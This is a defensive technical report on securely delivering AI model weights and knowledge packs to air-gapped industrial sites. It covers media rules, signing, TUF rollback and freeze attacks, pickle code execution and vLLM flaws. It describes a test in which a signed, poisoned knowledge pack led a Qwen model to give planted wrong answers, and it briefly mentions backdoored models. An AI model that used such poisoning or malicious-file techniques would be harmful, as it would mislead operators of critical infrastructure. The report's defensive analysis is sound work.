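Encryption mainly protects a lost or stolen drive from being read, and how well it does so depends on the product. In 2018, Carlo Meijer and Bernard van Gastel of Radboud University found that they could recover the data on several popular self-encrypting drives without the password. Theft in transit may be the main concern for a company's proprietary model, but it hardly matters for weights that anyone can download.

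The Nuclear Energy Institute distinguishes passive media, such as CDs, from active media, such as thumb drives and hard drives. A disc has no controller, so it can't register as a keyboard. Once the outside team has finalised a write-once disc, a computer inside the air gap can't add anything to it, so the disc works a bit like an inward data diode. The drive that reads the disc does have firmware, but it belongs to the site and stays there.

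The safest medium is therefore the least practical for large models. A site could tolerate using eight Blu-ray discs once a year, but probably not every two weeks. Tape is a possible compromise. An LTO-9 cartridge holds 18 terabytes, comes in a write-once version with a write-protect switch, and could record the whole model in about half an hour, but it needs an expensive drive at each end.

Most sites would do better to mix media. Patches, malware signatures, adapters and small knowledge packs fit on discs. Full weights can go on encrypted drives, as long as the outside drive goes no further than the kiosk, so that any hostile firmware on it can attack only the kiosk. A site should test this with a full-sized model before relying on it, because a drive that works for patches may be unable to store even one of the model's files. The Nuclear Energy Institute describes kiosks that read Windows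 formats such as FAT32 and NTFS, and FAT32 can't store a file much larger than 4 gigabytes.

### What the US rules require

Regulators of isolated industrial systems have had to accept removable media. *CIP-003-7 Supplemental Material* (2019), a set of notes to an older US power-grid standard, explains that staff need portable devices to carry files in and out because most grid control systems are isolated from untrusted networks. It also describes these devices as a potential means of attack.

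The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes the grid's security standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One of these standards, CIP-010-4, includes the rule on removable media at the more important grid sites. The rule covers storage that staff connect to a protected system or network for no more than 30 consecutive days.

A 2009 regulation requires every nuclear power reactor to have a cybersecurity plan, approved by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that protects the digital systems used for safety, security and emergency preparedness (NRC Office of the Inspector General, 2026). Plants typically base these plans on the NRC's guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, or on an industry template called NEI 08-09.

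| | NIST guide for industrial sites | Grid standard CIP-010-4 | Nuclear industry guidance (Nuclear Energy Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force | Advice | Mandatory for high- and medium-impact grid systems | One accepted way to meet a mandatory plan |
| Who may use media | Specific people, for specific purposes, with the organisation's own devices | Authorised users in authorised locations | People qualified under the plant's media programme |
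| Malware checks | Before and after use, with updated software | On a separate machine, with any threat dealt with before connection | At a kiosk, with more than one engine or a list of permitted files |
| Moving between systems | Reformat before use on different equipment | No specific rule | Keep each mobile device at one security level |
| Records | User, device serial number, date and time | Evidence of authorisation and checks | Kiosk logs, reviewed every 14 days unless a monitoring system collects them |

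CIP-010-4 is the least detailed of the three on handling media. Its section on removable media doesn't require encryption, a locked container or any particular treatment of the drive after use. But another part of the standard requires operators to verify the source and integrity of new software before installing it, when the supplier offers a way to do so, and this check protects a model update more than a locked container would.

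The nuclear guidance has the strictest requirements for the kiosk, where every untrusted drive has to be plugged in. The kiosk's wireless must be off, and it may connect to outside networks only through a one-way device. Its case needs a lock or a seal that reveals tampering. After at most five failed login attempts, the account should lock for at least 30 minutes. Plants can replace these measures with a documented alternative that addresses the same threat.

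Both sets of rules apply to equipment that matters to the grid or the reactor. They might not cover an assistant that answers questions about maintenance manuals on a separate network, but they would probably cover the same assistant on a protected control network. None of the three documents mentions model weights. A plant can easily apply the rules for drives and software to a model delivery, but they won't help it decide whether the model is any good.

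FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026) approved a successor standard, CIP-010-5, and a revised definition of removable media, mainly so that grid operators can make fuller use of virtual machines. Both take effect in 2028, and operators can adopt them early. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives the date as 1 April, but the formula it quotes points to 1 July. Under that formula, they take effect at the start of the first calendar quarter at least 24 months after 26 May 2026.

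The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) includes a proposed second revision of its cybersecurity guide. A companion draft, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), covers a newer, alternative regulation that applies to other reactor designs as well as today's. A plant writing a media procedure now should expect to revise it within a few years.

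### The Los Alamos delivery

The best-known hand delivery of a commercial AI model took place at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In January 2025, OpenAI announced in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* that it would work with Microsoft to put o1, or another of its o-series reasoning models, on the Venado supercomputer. Researchers from the Lawrence Livermore and Sandia laboratories would share it. Los Alamos said that month that Venado would be moving to a classified network.

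Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reported for Vox that an OpenAI representative arrived in May with armed security and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3. According to Keating, scientists first used the model for a wide range of research. In August, the laboratory moved Venado to a secure network so they could use it for weapons work. The move cut off a number of research projects that had been running on the machine.

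The laboratory's own account is vaguer about the date. In a statement of 28 August, the Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said that Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year" and was now running o3. *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025), published by its parent agency, the National Nuclear Security Administration, uses the same phrase. A move in early August would fit both accounts, but the laboratory may have moved Venado earlier and announced it in August.

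If Keating has the order of events right, the briefcases arrived about three months before Venado joined the secure network, so the machine was not yet classified. It is less clear whether the delivery crossed an air gap, because neither his article nor the laboratory's statement describes Venado's connections before the move. Keating does describe the laboratory's computers as a closed system with no connection to the wider internet, which may have been true of Venado in May.

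The guards and locked cases were probably meant mainly to protect OpenAI's weights, which are a valuable trade secret. They would do little to protect the laboratory from anything harmful on the drives. For that, the laboratory would need signatures, scans and an import station, and it may well have used all of them.

The public accounts leave out nearly everything that another site would want to copy. They don't specify what kind of drives were in the cases, whether OpenAI encrypted or signed the weights, who held the keys, how the laboratory checked the files on arrival, how the software to run the model got there, or what happened to the drives. One commenter replying to a forum post about the article, in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, expected most of the relevant information to be classified, which is probably right.

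For updates, the most important missing detail is how a successor to o3 would be installed. The May delivery was a first installation, on a machine that, by Keating's account, had not yet joined the secure network. Any later model has to enter a classified system under stricter rules, and no public account describes that happening.

### Attacks that arrived on a drive

In 2008 somebody plugged an infected memory stick into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The worm on it, agent.btz, spread through both unclassified and classified networks. William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, described the incident in *Foreign Affairs* in 2010 and blamed a foreign intelligence agency. *Wired* reported that year that some people who dealt with the worm doubted it was a deliberate attack on the military. The clean-up took about 14 months, and the Pentagon banned USB drives for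 more than a year of that time.

Agent.btz relied on AutoRun, a Windows feature that could start a program as soon as a user connected a drive. NIST still lists disabling AutoRun as a precaution. The Pentagon's ban on drives worked as an emergency measure, but an isolated network can't receive patches without removable media. The Pentagon therefore eventually allowed some drives again under tighter control.

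Stuxnet, which a Belarusian antivirus company discovered in June 2010, could infect a computer from a memory stick even with AutoRun turned off. It exploited a flaw in how Windows displayed shortcut icons, so a user only had to open a folder on the stick to run it. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it changed the speed of the centrifuges and hid the changes from operators. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Researchers and journalists widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially acknowledged responsibility.

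The attackers apparently didn't need to reach Natanz directly. The security company Symantec traced the infections it had recorded to five organisations in Iran, and a contractor most likely then carried the worm into the plant on a drive or laptop. AI sites also use contractors, such as firms that install servers or tune models, and these contractors often bring their own drives. This is a good reason for NIST's rule against trusting anybody else's devices.

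Stuxnet's drivers also had valid digital signatures. They were signed with private keys stolen from Realtek and JMicron, two Taiwanese hardware makers, so Windows accepted the drivers as genuine. The issuer revoked the certificates in July 2010, but an isolated computer can't detect a revocation until someone carries in an updated list. A site can limit the damage from a stolen key by tying each key to one purpose, so that a key for network drivers, for example, can't approve anything else.

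Once inside, Stuxnet could update itself over the local network. When two infected computers connected, the one with the older version copied the newer one. A single memory stick carrying a new version could therefore update the malware across an isolated plant. Because Stuxnet carried its own instructions, it could do its damage without contacting its builders, so an inward data diode would not have protected the centrifuges.

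Most malware built for air-gapped networks has been for spying, which is harder because the attacker also has to get the stolen data out. In 2021 the security company ESET reviewed 17 such toolkits, found over about 15 years. All of them used USB drives to cross the gap and attacked Windows, and more than three-quarters used malicious shortcut or AutoRun files. The review covered only publicly described malware, so it shows which methods are common but may miss the best ones. Researchers have shown in laboratories that malware can also leak data from isolated computers through sound, light or radio emissions, but ESET found no attackers doing so.

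ESET's 2024 report on GoldenJackal, a spying group of unknown origin, describes how malware on USB drives can carry data out of an isolated computer as well as get into it. The group infected an internet-connected computer with malware that copied itself to a USB drive when someone plugged one in. When a user took the drive to an isolated computer and opened what looked like a folder, the malware ran and saved information about that computer on the drive. Once the drive was back in the connected computer, the malware there sent this information to the attackers and put new programs from them on the drive for its next trip to the isolated computer.

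ESET found GoldenJackal's tools at a South Asian embassy in Belarus, starting in 2019, and at a European government organisation between 2022 and 2024. In about five years, the group had built two separate toolsets for attacking air-gapped systems. Both relied on people using the same drives on both sides of the air gap. If drives only travel inward, or if staff use write-once discs, the stolen data stays inside and the attackers never learn what they have reached.

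Attackers still use these methods. In April 2025 Symantec reported that the Russian group Shuckworm had attacked a Western country's military mission in Ukraine, apparently starting from an infected removable drive. In February 2026 the security company Zscaler described a campaign by the North Korean group APT37. One tool used removable drives to carry commands and stolen data between connected and isolated computers, and another spread by replacing files on the drives with malicious shortcuts. Forescout's *NIST Compliance for SP 1334* warns that Ramnit, an old program for stealing banking details, is now infecting engineers' workstations from USB drives. Forescout sells protection against this, but the claim is plausible because ordinary malware spreads to any drive it can find, even if its makers aren't targeting the site.

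These attacks exploited the drive, the operating system or the habits of the person carrying the files, and none hid inside a model. An import station that runs something other than Windows and ignores shortcut files would have stopped many of them. It would not have stopped GoldenJackal's attacks through shared drives if staff could still have plugged those drives into other machines. For this reason, NIST also recommends blocking unused ports on every other machine, with epoxy if necessary.

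## What does a signature on a model prove, and how is it checked offline?

A digital signature protects a model's files no matter who carries them or how many machines they pass through, whereas a sealed bag and a courier log protect only the drive. A valid signature proves that someone with a particular private key approved exactly these bytes. The files may still be out of date, the key may have been stolen, and the model may perform badly. An isolated site has to deal with these problems using only what it has already imported.

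### Signing a model made of many files

A large model may arrive as 200 files of weights, plus a tokenizer and some settings files. If the publisher signed each file separately, the recipient would have more than 200 signatures to fetch and check, and could also end up with a mixture of validly signed files from two releases. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), therefore recommends one signed manifest for the whole collection. The paper's contributors include staff from Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA.

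The publisher hashes each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest. To save time on a large model, a computer can hash several files at once and split the largest ones into pieces to hash separately. The manifest needs a fixed layout, because even a stray space would change the signed bytes. The publisher saves the manifest and the signature in a small file next to the model.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for the small file that holds a model's signature. Because this file is separate from the model, the format works with any type of weights file, and signing doesn't change the weights. Red Hat's *Model Transparency*, the manual for one version of the signing tool, describes the signature file's three layers. The innermost lists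 the model's files and their hashes. An envelope around it adds the signature, and an outer bundle adds whatever a verifier needs to check that signature, such as a certificate.

The tool builds a new manifest from the files on disk and compares it with the signed one, so it can catch added files as well as altered ones. It ignores files belonging to the version-control program Git, which the signature doesn't cover. The person running the check also has to specify whose signature to expect. According to Red Hat's manual, there is no sensible default, since anyone can make a valid signature with their own key.

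CoSAI advises checking a model straight after download and again just before loading it into memory. For a 700-gigabyte model on a disk that reads 500 megabytes per second, each check takes at least 23 minutes, a long wait whenever a server restarts. A site can shorten this by checking only the files it uses, since publishers often supply the same model in several formats. It could also do the full check when it installs the model and then keep the files on storage that the inference server can't write to.

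NVIDIA has used this format since March 2025 to sign every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, according to CoSAI. If a publisher doesn't sign its models, the outside team can only hash what it downloaded, compare the hashes with any the publisher has posted, and add its own signature to the result.

A signature can also cover claims about a model, such as which data its makers used or how it scored on a test. The signature proves who made the claim, and the recipient decides whether to believe it. CoSAI accepts that signing doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. But its paper goes too far in suggesting that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability", since a signature could just as easily help prove that a company released a badly tested model.

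### Plain keys, certificates and Sigstore

The OMS format accepts several kinds of key, and they differ in what an offline site needs in order to check them.

| Method | What the site needs inside | What it can't see offline |
|---|---|---|
| Plain key | The publisher's public key, received by a trusted route | Theft of the key, until somebody reports it |
| Certificate | The issuing authority's root certificate, a reliable clock and a recent revocation list | Revocations since the last list |
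| Sigstore | A trust root file, the expected signer's identity, and the certificate and log proof that come with the model | Revocations since the date of the trust root, and new log entries |

A plain public key is the simplest option, because a site can receive it once, perhaps in person, and use it for years. But it has no expiry date and no built-in way to cancel it. If a thief copies the matching private key, staff at the site have to learn of the theft and delete the public key by hand.

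A certificate is an authority's signed statement that a key belongs to a named organisation for a set period. Its expiry causes trouble at sites that keep software for a long time. Suppose a publisher signs a driver in 2026 with a certificate that expires in 2027. A site checking the signature in 2028 can't tell whether the publisher signed the driver before the certificate expired or someone misused the key afterwards. A trusted timestamp solves this, because an independent service signs the hash together with the time. CNCF's *Join Notary Project at KubeCon CloudNativeCon Europe 2024* (2024) announced support for such timestamps in the next release of Notation, a tool for signing software containers. Publishers would then no longer need to re-sign everything before their certificates expired. Notation can also sign and verify files on a local disk without a network.

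Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need for long-lived private keys. The signer logs in with an account such as Google or GitHub, and Sigstore issues a certificate linking that account to a new key. The certificate lasts about ten minutes, according to the certificate-management company Evertrust. The signer's computer signs the model and destroys the private key. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit without leaving evidence, and returns a timestamp and proof that the log contains the entry.

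Sigstore's method works quite well at an air-gapped site because the certificate and the log proof travel with the model. The inside network needs a trust root, a file with the public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log. It can use these keys to confirm that the log recorded the signature during the ten minutes when the certificate was valid. This check compares two recorded times, so it doesn't depend on the site's clock.

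GitHub's *Verify attestations offline* explains how to check software built on GitHub, which could include an inference server. Staff bring in GitHub's checking tool, the software, its signature bundle and a trust root file. The trust root file has no expiry date, so anything signed before it was generated will keep passing. Anything signed later will pass until Sigstore changes its keys, typically a few times a year. Staff won't know if Sigstore has revoked a key since the file was generated. GitHub recommends generating a new trust root file with every import of signed material.

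An attacker who can replace both the model and the new trust root can make any model pass the signature check. The operator should therefore sign the new trust root outside the air gap with a key that the inside network already trusts.

GitHub also warns that the offline check can't detect when a project has moved and a stranger has taken over its old name, because the check compares the project's name with the one recorded at signing. Each project also has a permanent ID number, which the outside team can look up and send in for staff inside to compare with the one in the certificate.

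The public log lets publishers notice misuse, because a signature they didn't make will appear there under their name. An isolated site can't watch the log and depends on the publisher to do so. Some organisations run a private Sigstore service, and Red Hat's tool can fetch that service's new keys automatically. This doesn't work across an air gap, but the tool also accepts a fixed trust file.

### The vendor's signature and the operator's

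A vendor's signature shows that the vendor released the model. It doesn't show that the plant's operator wants this version, has tested it or has a licence for it. Only the operator can vouch for those things, with its own signature.

Notary Project's *Project overview* describes how an invented company, ACME Rockets, imports a supplier's software. ACME scans the software, confirms that it meets the company's requirements and adds an ACME signature. ACME runs nothing in production without that signature. CoSAI's design allows the same for models, since anyone can attach a separate signed statement without changing the vendor's. The operator's statement can be a few lines long, giving the model's version, the date, the machines that may run it, and one hash that represents the whole manifest.

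If both signatures are required, an attacker who steals the vendor's key still can't get a model past the operator's check, and an attacker who breaks into the operator's outside network still can't produce the vendor's signature. If the operator compresses the weights, they no longer match the vendor's manifest. CoSAI then treats the operator as a new producer that should sign the result. The operator's signature is the only one that covers the compressed weights, and ideally it comes with a record of the original hash and the conversion settings.

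The operator may also need more than one signature. The outside team signs the drive to record what left the outside network, and the import station adds a signature after the scans to record what passed. Inference servers should require the import station's signature, because the outside team's computers are connected to the internet and an attacker is more likely to control them. This also simplifies the inside network, because each server needs only one local key instead of the keys and certificate formats of a dozen vendors.

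### Keeping and replacing private keys

A private key stored as an ordinary file is easy to steal, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Red Hat's tool can instead use a key inside a hardware device, through a standard interface called PKCS #11. A good device signs without ever releasing the key, so an attacker has to steal the device or trick somebody into using it.

There is a serious risk that attackers will get malicious code signed without stealing the key. CoSAI cites SolarWinds, a software company breached before December 2020, as a case of leaked signing keys. But in the best-known part of that attack, the intruders didn't need the key. They put malicious code into the company's build system, and SolarWinds signed the result itself. Better key storage would not have stopped this, but an independent check before signing might have.

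Threshold signing makes theft and trickery harder by requiring several people's keys. Suppose three people each hold a key and any two must sign. If each key has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is about 0.03%, compared with 1% for a single key. If one key is lost, the other two people can still sign. Storing all three keys in the same safe gives much less protection, since one burglary could take them all.

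Losing a key can do as much harm as having it stolen. Foundries.io, which sells an update service for connected devices, warns customers in *Offline Factory TUF Keys* never to lose the file holding their master keys. Without it, they can't change any other key and eventually can't deliver updates. An air-gapped site could recover if someone visited every machine and installed a new public key by hand. That is manageable for ten servers in one room, but not for equipment spread across a country.

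Offline sites also learn late that a key is no longer safe, as with the stolen certificates behind Stuxnet. A revocation notice is only a few kilobytes, so a site can bring it in by an emergency route much faster than the one for models, such as a single write-once disc with two approvers. The notice also needs a signature, because an attacker could otherwise forge one that cancels the real publisher's key and leaves the site unable to accept anything.

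### Old versions with valid signatures

An ordinary signature shows that nobody has changed a file since its publisher signed it (integrity), but not that the file is the current version (freshness). If the publisher fixes a serious flaw in version 14 of an inference server, its signature on version 13 is still mathematically valid.

An attacker who controls deliveries can mislead a site without forging a signature. In a rollback attack, the attacker passes off version 13 as an update at a site that already has 14. In a freeze attack, the attacker withholds version 14, so the site keeps running 13 and its operators think it is up to date. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines pieces that were never current together, such as new weights with an old inference server. One signed manifest prevents mixing among a model's own files, but it doesn't help when the weights and the server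 come in separate packages.

The Update Framework (TUF) is the best-known defence. Work on it began in late 2009, after two of its designers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. TUF splits signing among four roles. The lifetimes in this table are example settings from Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files*.

| Role | What its signed file contains | Where the private key belongs | Example lifetime |
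|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The valid keys for every role, and how many must sign | Offline | 26 weeks |
| Targets | The approved files, with sizes and hashes | Offline | 26 weeks |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Offline | 26 weeks |
| Timestamp | The version and hash of the current snapshot | Online, signing automatically | 10 days |

Suppose a plant receives weights and software under separate targets files. Its last delivery had timestamp version 61, which pointed to snapshot version 30. That snapshot listed version 14 of the weights targets file and version 9 of the software targets file. The plant's computer stored all four numbers. The newest delivery has timestamp 65, snapshot 31, weights 15 and software 10.

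To attempt a rollback, an attacker replaces the whole delivery with one from last year, which has timestamp version 52. The computer compares this with the version it has stored, 61, then rejects the delivery and reports a rollback. If the attacker keeps the new timestamp but swaps in an old snapshot, the snapshot's hash doesn't match the one in the timestamp.

In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker swaps the software file for version 9 and leaves everything else new. The old file has a valid signature, and the plant has accepted it before. But snapshot 31 lists software version 10, so the computer stops.

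A freeze, in which the attacker keeps delivering timestamp 61 month after month, is harder to detect. TUF accepts an unchanged version number as normal because most checks for updates find nothing new. The computer can detect the attack only after timestamp 61 expires, when it rejects it and reports a possible freeze.

The timestamp expires quickly and must be signed often, so its key stays on a connected machine. Anyone who stole that key could make an old snapshot look current until the snapshot itself expired, but couldn't approve a new file without also having enough targets and snapshot keys to meet the thresholds. TUF keeps those keys offline.

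TUF can also replace its own keys. Each new root file needs signatures from enough of the old keys and enough of the new ones. If a site holds root file 3 and the publisher has issued root file 6, the site imports 4, 5 and 6 and checks each against the one before. It doesn't matter if 4 and 5 have expired, as long as 6 has not. A site that has had no updates for years can catch up if the delivery contains every root file it missed.

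If attackers steal enough root keys to meet the threshold, the only remedy is to install new ones outside the normal update process. TUF's designers advise assuming that the attackers have already taken over the machines by then.

### What expiry does to a site that misses a delivery

With Red Hat's example settings, an air-gapped site could reject a legitimate update. Suppose the publisher signs the timestamp on 1 March. The outside team scans the files and seals the drive on 4 March, couriers deliver it on 6 March, and the import station quarantines the files until 13 March. The timestamp expires on 11 March, so the site rejects the update.

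TUF stops the update and leaves the response to the operator, so the model already in service keeps running. However, the site is stuck on an old version, which is what a freeze attacker would have wanted. *Why does it need to be so TUF?*, Sigstore's explanation of the framework, calls this regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part".

Products for offline devices avoid this problem by giving signed files longer lifetimes. According to *Offline Updates*, Foundries.io's production timestamps last seven days online, but customers can create offline bundles that last up to a year. A bundle expires when the earliest of its signed files does, and the device then rejects it. The customer can refresh the signed files without rebuilding the rest. If a 700-gigabyte model arrives late but its weights haven't changed, the customer might need to bring in only a few kilobytes of new signed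 files on a disc.

A longer lifetime gives an attacker longer to withhold updates unnoticed. One way to choose the lifetime is to add up the delays the site will tolerate. If deliveries leave every 31 days and take 14 days from signing to release, a site that wants to tolerate one missed delivery needs its current files to stay valid for 76 days, because it must cover two 31-day intervals plus the 14 days. An attacker could then withhold updates for up to 76 days before the site noticed. The site should run the expiry check every day, because a check that runs only when a drive arrives can't detect that drives have stopped coming. A site with an inward diode can use a much shorter lifetime, since a new timestamp can cross automatically every hour.

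Uptane, a version of TUF designed for cars, has a separate set of rules for equipment that can't connect. In *Offline Updates*, Oster and Wise (2021) wanted to deliver updates on a drive that couldn't be used for rollback attacks indefinitely, since the software on an old drive is still validly signed. Their design adds new signing roles for offline updates, with their own version numbers and expiry dates. The drive carries every root file since version 1. The device skips one expiry check, for a snapshot that Uptane normally renews too often for offline use, but it still checks the expiry dates of the offline files.

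Foundries.io explains that if a customer changes its root key, a fully offline device keeps accepting unexpired bundles made under the old key until it installs one made under the new key. If bundles are valid for a year, an old-key bundle could therefore remain usable for months after the change. After a suspected key theft, a site should bring in the new root file at once instead of waiting for the next model.

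Expiry checks depend on the server's clock. Without internet time the clock can drift, and anyone who can set it back can make an expired file look valid. TUF's specification still lists incorrect clocks as an open question. Oster and Wise have the device use either the current time or the latest time it has from a secure source. Fuchsia's *RFC-0134* (2021), a design note for a Google operating system, describes devices that report a fixed "backstop" time until they can synchronise. The backstop is roughly the build date of the system software, so it may be months behind. An air-gapped site could similarly reject any clock reading earlier than the newest signed date it has accepted. Version numbers can be checked without a clock, but checking them doesn't show whether someone is holding back newer versions.

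### The Raspberry Pi update tests

Feretzakis and Papaspyridis measured the overhead of these extra checks on a Raspberry Pi 5 with 16 gigabytes of memory. Their knowledge pack contained 950 passages from 28 Wikipedia articles. For the update tests, they added five fields to the pack's signed manifest: a pack name, a sequence number that must rise with every release, an expiry time, the name of the signing key, and details of the embedding model, which turns text into numbers that a computer can search. An index made with one embedding model does not work with another.

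The researchers compared two verifiers. The basic one accepted a signature from any key in its trust store and checked every file's hash. The layered one also checked the hashes, but it accepted only a signature from the key named in the manifest, and only if that key had not been revoked. It also required the pack to have a higher sequence number than the installed one, an expiry time in the future and a matching embedding model. The researchers presented one good pack, nine bad ones and a separate pack with false contents.

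| Pack | Basic verifier | Layered verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and newer | Accepted | Accepted |
| Older version (rollback) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Current version issued again (replay) | Accepted | Rejected |
| Expired | Accepted | Rejected |
| Made for a different embedding model | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key | Accepted | Rejected |
| Signed with a revoked key, but naming the current one | Accepted | Rejected |
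| Signed with an unknown key | Rejected | Rejected |
| One passage altered | Rejected | Rejected |
| Index from a different build | Rejected | Rejected |

The basic verifier accepted six of the nine bad packs, and the layered one rejected all nine. The median time to check the valid pack was 4.53 milliseconds for the basic verifier and 4.55 for the layered one. A 700-gigabyte model would take far longer to hash, but the layered verifier's additional checks only read a few lines of the manifest, so they should still take almost no time.

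The original version of the layered verifier could accept a pack signed with a revoked key. It tried every key in its trust store, including a revoked one, and then looked at the key named in the manifest to decide whether the signer was still trusted. An attacker with the revoked key could sign a pack, name the current key in the manifest, and pass both checks. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis found the mistake during review, changed the verifier to use only the named key, added the attack to their tests and reran them all.

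This mistake is a better guide to the real risk than the perfect score. The same researchers wrote the nine attacks and the check for each, so the result shows that the corrected checks work as intended, but not how well they would hold up against an outsider with time to look for gaps. The researchers also list several untested assumptions: an attacker can't reset the stored sequence number, updates to the list of trusted keys have their own authentication, the device activates the same bytes it verified, and a power cut partway through an update doesn't leave the device in an inconsistent state. An attacker at a real site would probably start by targeting one of these assumptions.

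They also created the signing key on the Raspberry Pi itself for convenience. A real publisher would keep the key elsewhere, so that anyone who broke into the device couldn't sign packs. Both researchers work for securagen.ai, a company that develops commercial software in this area, so they have an interest in showing that offline AI can be trustworthy. They used open-source software and released their code and results, so others can repeat the tests.

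### A poisoned pack with a valid signature

The same experiment tested what happens when the publisher signs false information. The researchers first measured how well their system answered questions from honest passages. They used 300 questions: 100 with an answer in the pack, 100 on topics in the pack but labelled as unanswerable from the relevant passage, and 100 about articles left out of the pack. They gave three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model the best-matching passages for each question and told the models to answer only from those passages or decline.

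The models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters each gave 75 of the 100 available answers when they received three passages, and the 1.5-billion model gave 27. On a stricter measure that penalises rambling, the 7-billion model scored 74 and the 3-billion model scored 31. The 7-billion model took a median of 50 seconds per question, compared with 22. The 3-billion model's score fell from 75 to 52 when it received five passages instead of three.

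Several checks were meant to catch bad answers. One rejected replies that contained a citation but no text, which cut the smallest model's error rate among answered questions from 81% to 46%. Another blocked a question if no passage resembled it closely enough. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this check scored 0.97 at recognising questions about missing articles, but only 0.68 on unanswerable questions about familiar topics. Another program judged whether the passages supported the answer, but it was not much better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones.

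The researchers then chose 30 questions that the 3-billion-parameter model had answered correctly. For each, they wrote five short passages that repeated the question and stated a wrong answer. They added these 150 passages to the pack, gave it a higher sequence number and signed it with the current key. Both verifiers correctly accepted it, because the signature, version and date were all valid.

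The model's correct answers on those questions fell from 30 to zero. It gave the planted answer to 14, declined to answer 15 and gave some other answer to one. The false passages took up an average of 2.9 of the three available places. They averaged 0.80 on the similarity check, against a threshold of 0.50, because they repeated the wording of the questions. The support check gave the planted answers an average probability of 0.92 because the passages did support them. Of the 14 planted answers, 13 passed every check. The other failed because its wording didn't match any passage exactly.

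The test favored the attacker, because the false passages added almost 16% to the pack and the researchers picked only questions the model had got right. The attack was also crude, with passages written from a template that a human editor might easily notice. The test covered one device in simulated isolation, one family of models and one set of English questions, so the exact rates don't carry over to a plant's maintenance manuals. The basic result still holds, because a publisher who signs a false document produces a valid signature.

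Feretzakis and Papaspyridis conclude that a pack must be checked for false content before it is signed, by editing it, recording where each document came from, and deliberately trying to poison it as a test. The operator can repeat some of this before countersigning. A program can list every passage that is new or different since the last accepted pack, and one person could read 150 short passages in an afternoon. The operator can't check a new set of weights for a backdoor by reading it in a similar way.

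## How can a correctly signed model still be dangerous, and what can be checked before it is let in?

The poisoned knowledge pack passed every signature check because its publisher had signed false text. A signed model can also be dangerous because its files contain code that runs when a program opens them, because they exploit a bug in that program, or because the model has learned to misbehave. An importer can keep out most hidden code by requiring a safer file format, and can fix known bugs by updating the program. Learned misbehaviour is much harder to deal with because nobody has a reliable way to find it.

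### Files that run code when opened

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects to disk, and PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, saves weights in it. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, some of which tell Python to import and call a function. A legitimate model file uses these to rebuild tables of numbers, but a malicious one can call a function that runs commands on the computer. The commands run while the model is loading, with all the permissions of the account that opened the file.

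Public model hubs scan pickle files. Static scanners read a file's instructions without running them and check the functions the file calls against a list of forbidden or permitted ones. Dynamic scanners load the model in a sealed environment and monitor what it does. *PickleBall* (2025) describes test files that got past both kinds. One wrote to a file of the attacker's choice, and a static scanner missed it because the function it used wasn't on the forbidden list. A dynamic scanner flagged another test file as malicious, but only after the harmful call had run.

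Scanner makers can add each missed function to their lists, but Python has many functions that can do harm, and *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) calls such lists inherently incomplete. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, July 2026) reported files that evaded scanners, model hubs and even PyTorch's restricted loading mode, which is on by default and is supposed to admit only weights. It also cites two surveys of real models, one that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 and another that found 14 among 12,793. Malicious files are therefore rare, although neither survey could count the ones its scanner missed.

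The safetensors format avoids the problem because its files hold only tables of numbers and a header describing them, with no instructions to run. A program loads the model by copying the numbers into memory, so a scanner doesn't need to guess which function calls are harmful.

The safetensors format protects only the weights file. A model usually arrives as a folder, which may also contain Python files that define a new type of model and a settings file that points the inference server to them. If the server is configured to allow it, loading the model runs those Python files, even when all the weights are in safetensors.

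### Bugs in the programs that read models

vLLM, the inference server used at Bonn, has a setting that is supposed to stop a model's own Python files from running. In January 2026 a vulnerability database recorded that vLLM ran them even with the setting off (OSV's *GHSA-2pc9-4j83-qjmr* (2026)). The code ran as the server started, and it could come from a local folder as well as from the internet. An air gap therefore gives no protection once somebody has carried the folder in.

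A site that installed the January fix was still exposed. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27893*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, two of vLLM's own files always allowed outside code to run, whatever the operator chose. The security company Rapid7 says the flaw affects Nemotron VL and Kimi K2.5, and describes it as an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws (Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944*). In June, NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) recorded that a malicious model could also run code because vLLM's developers had written a security check as an "assert" statement, which Python skips in optimised mode.

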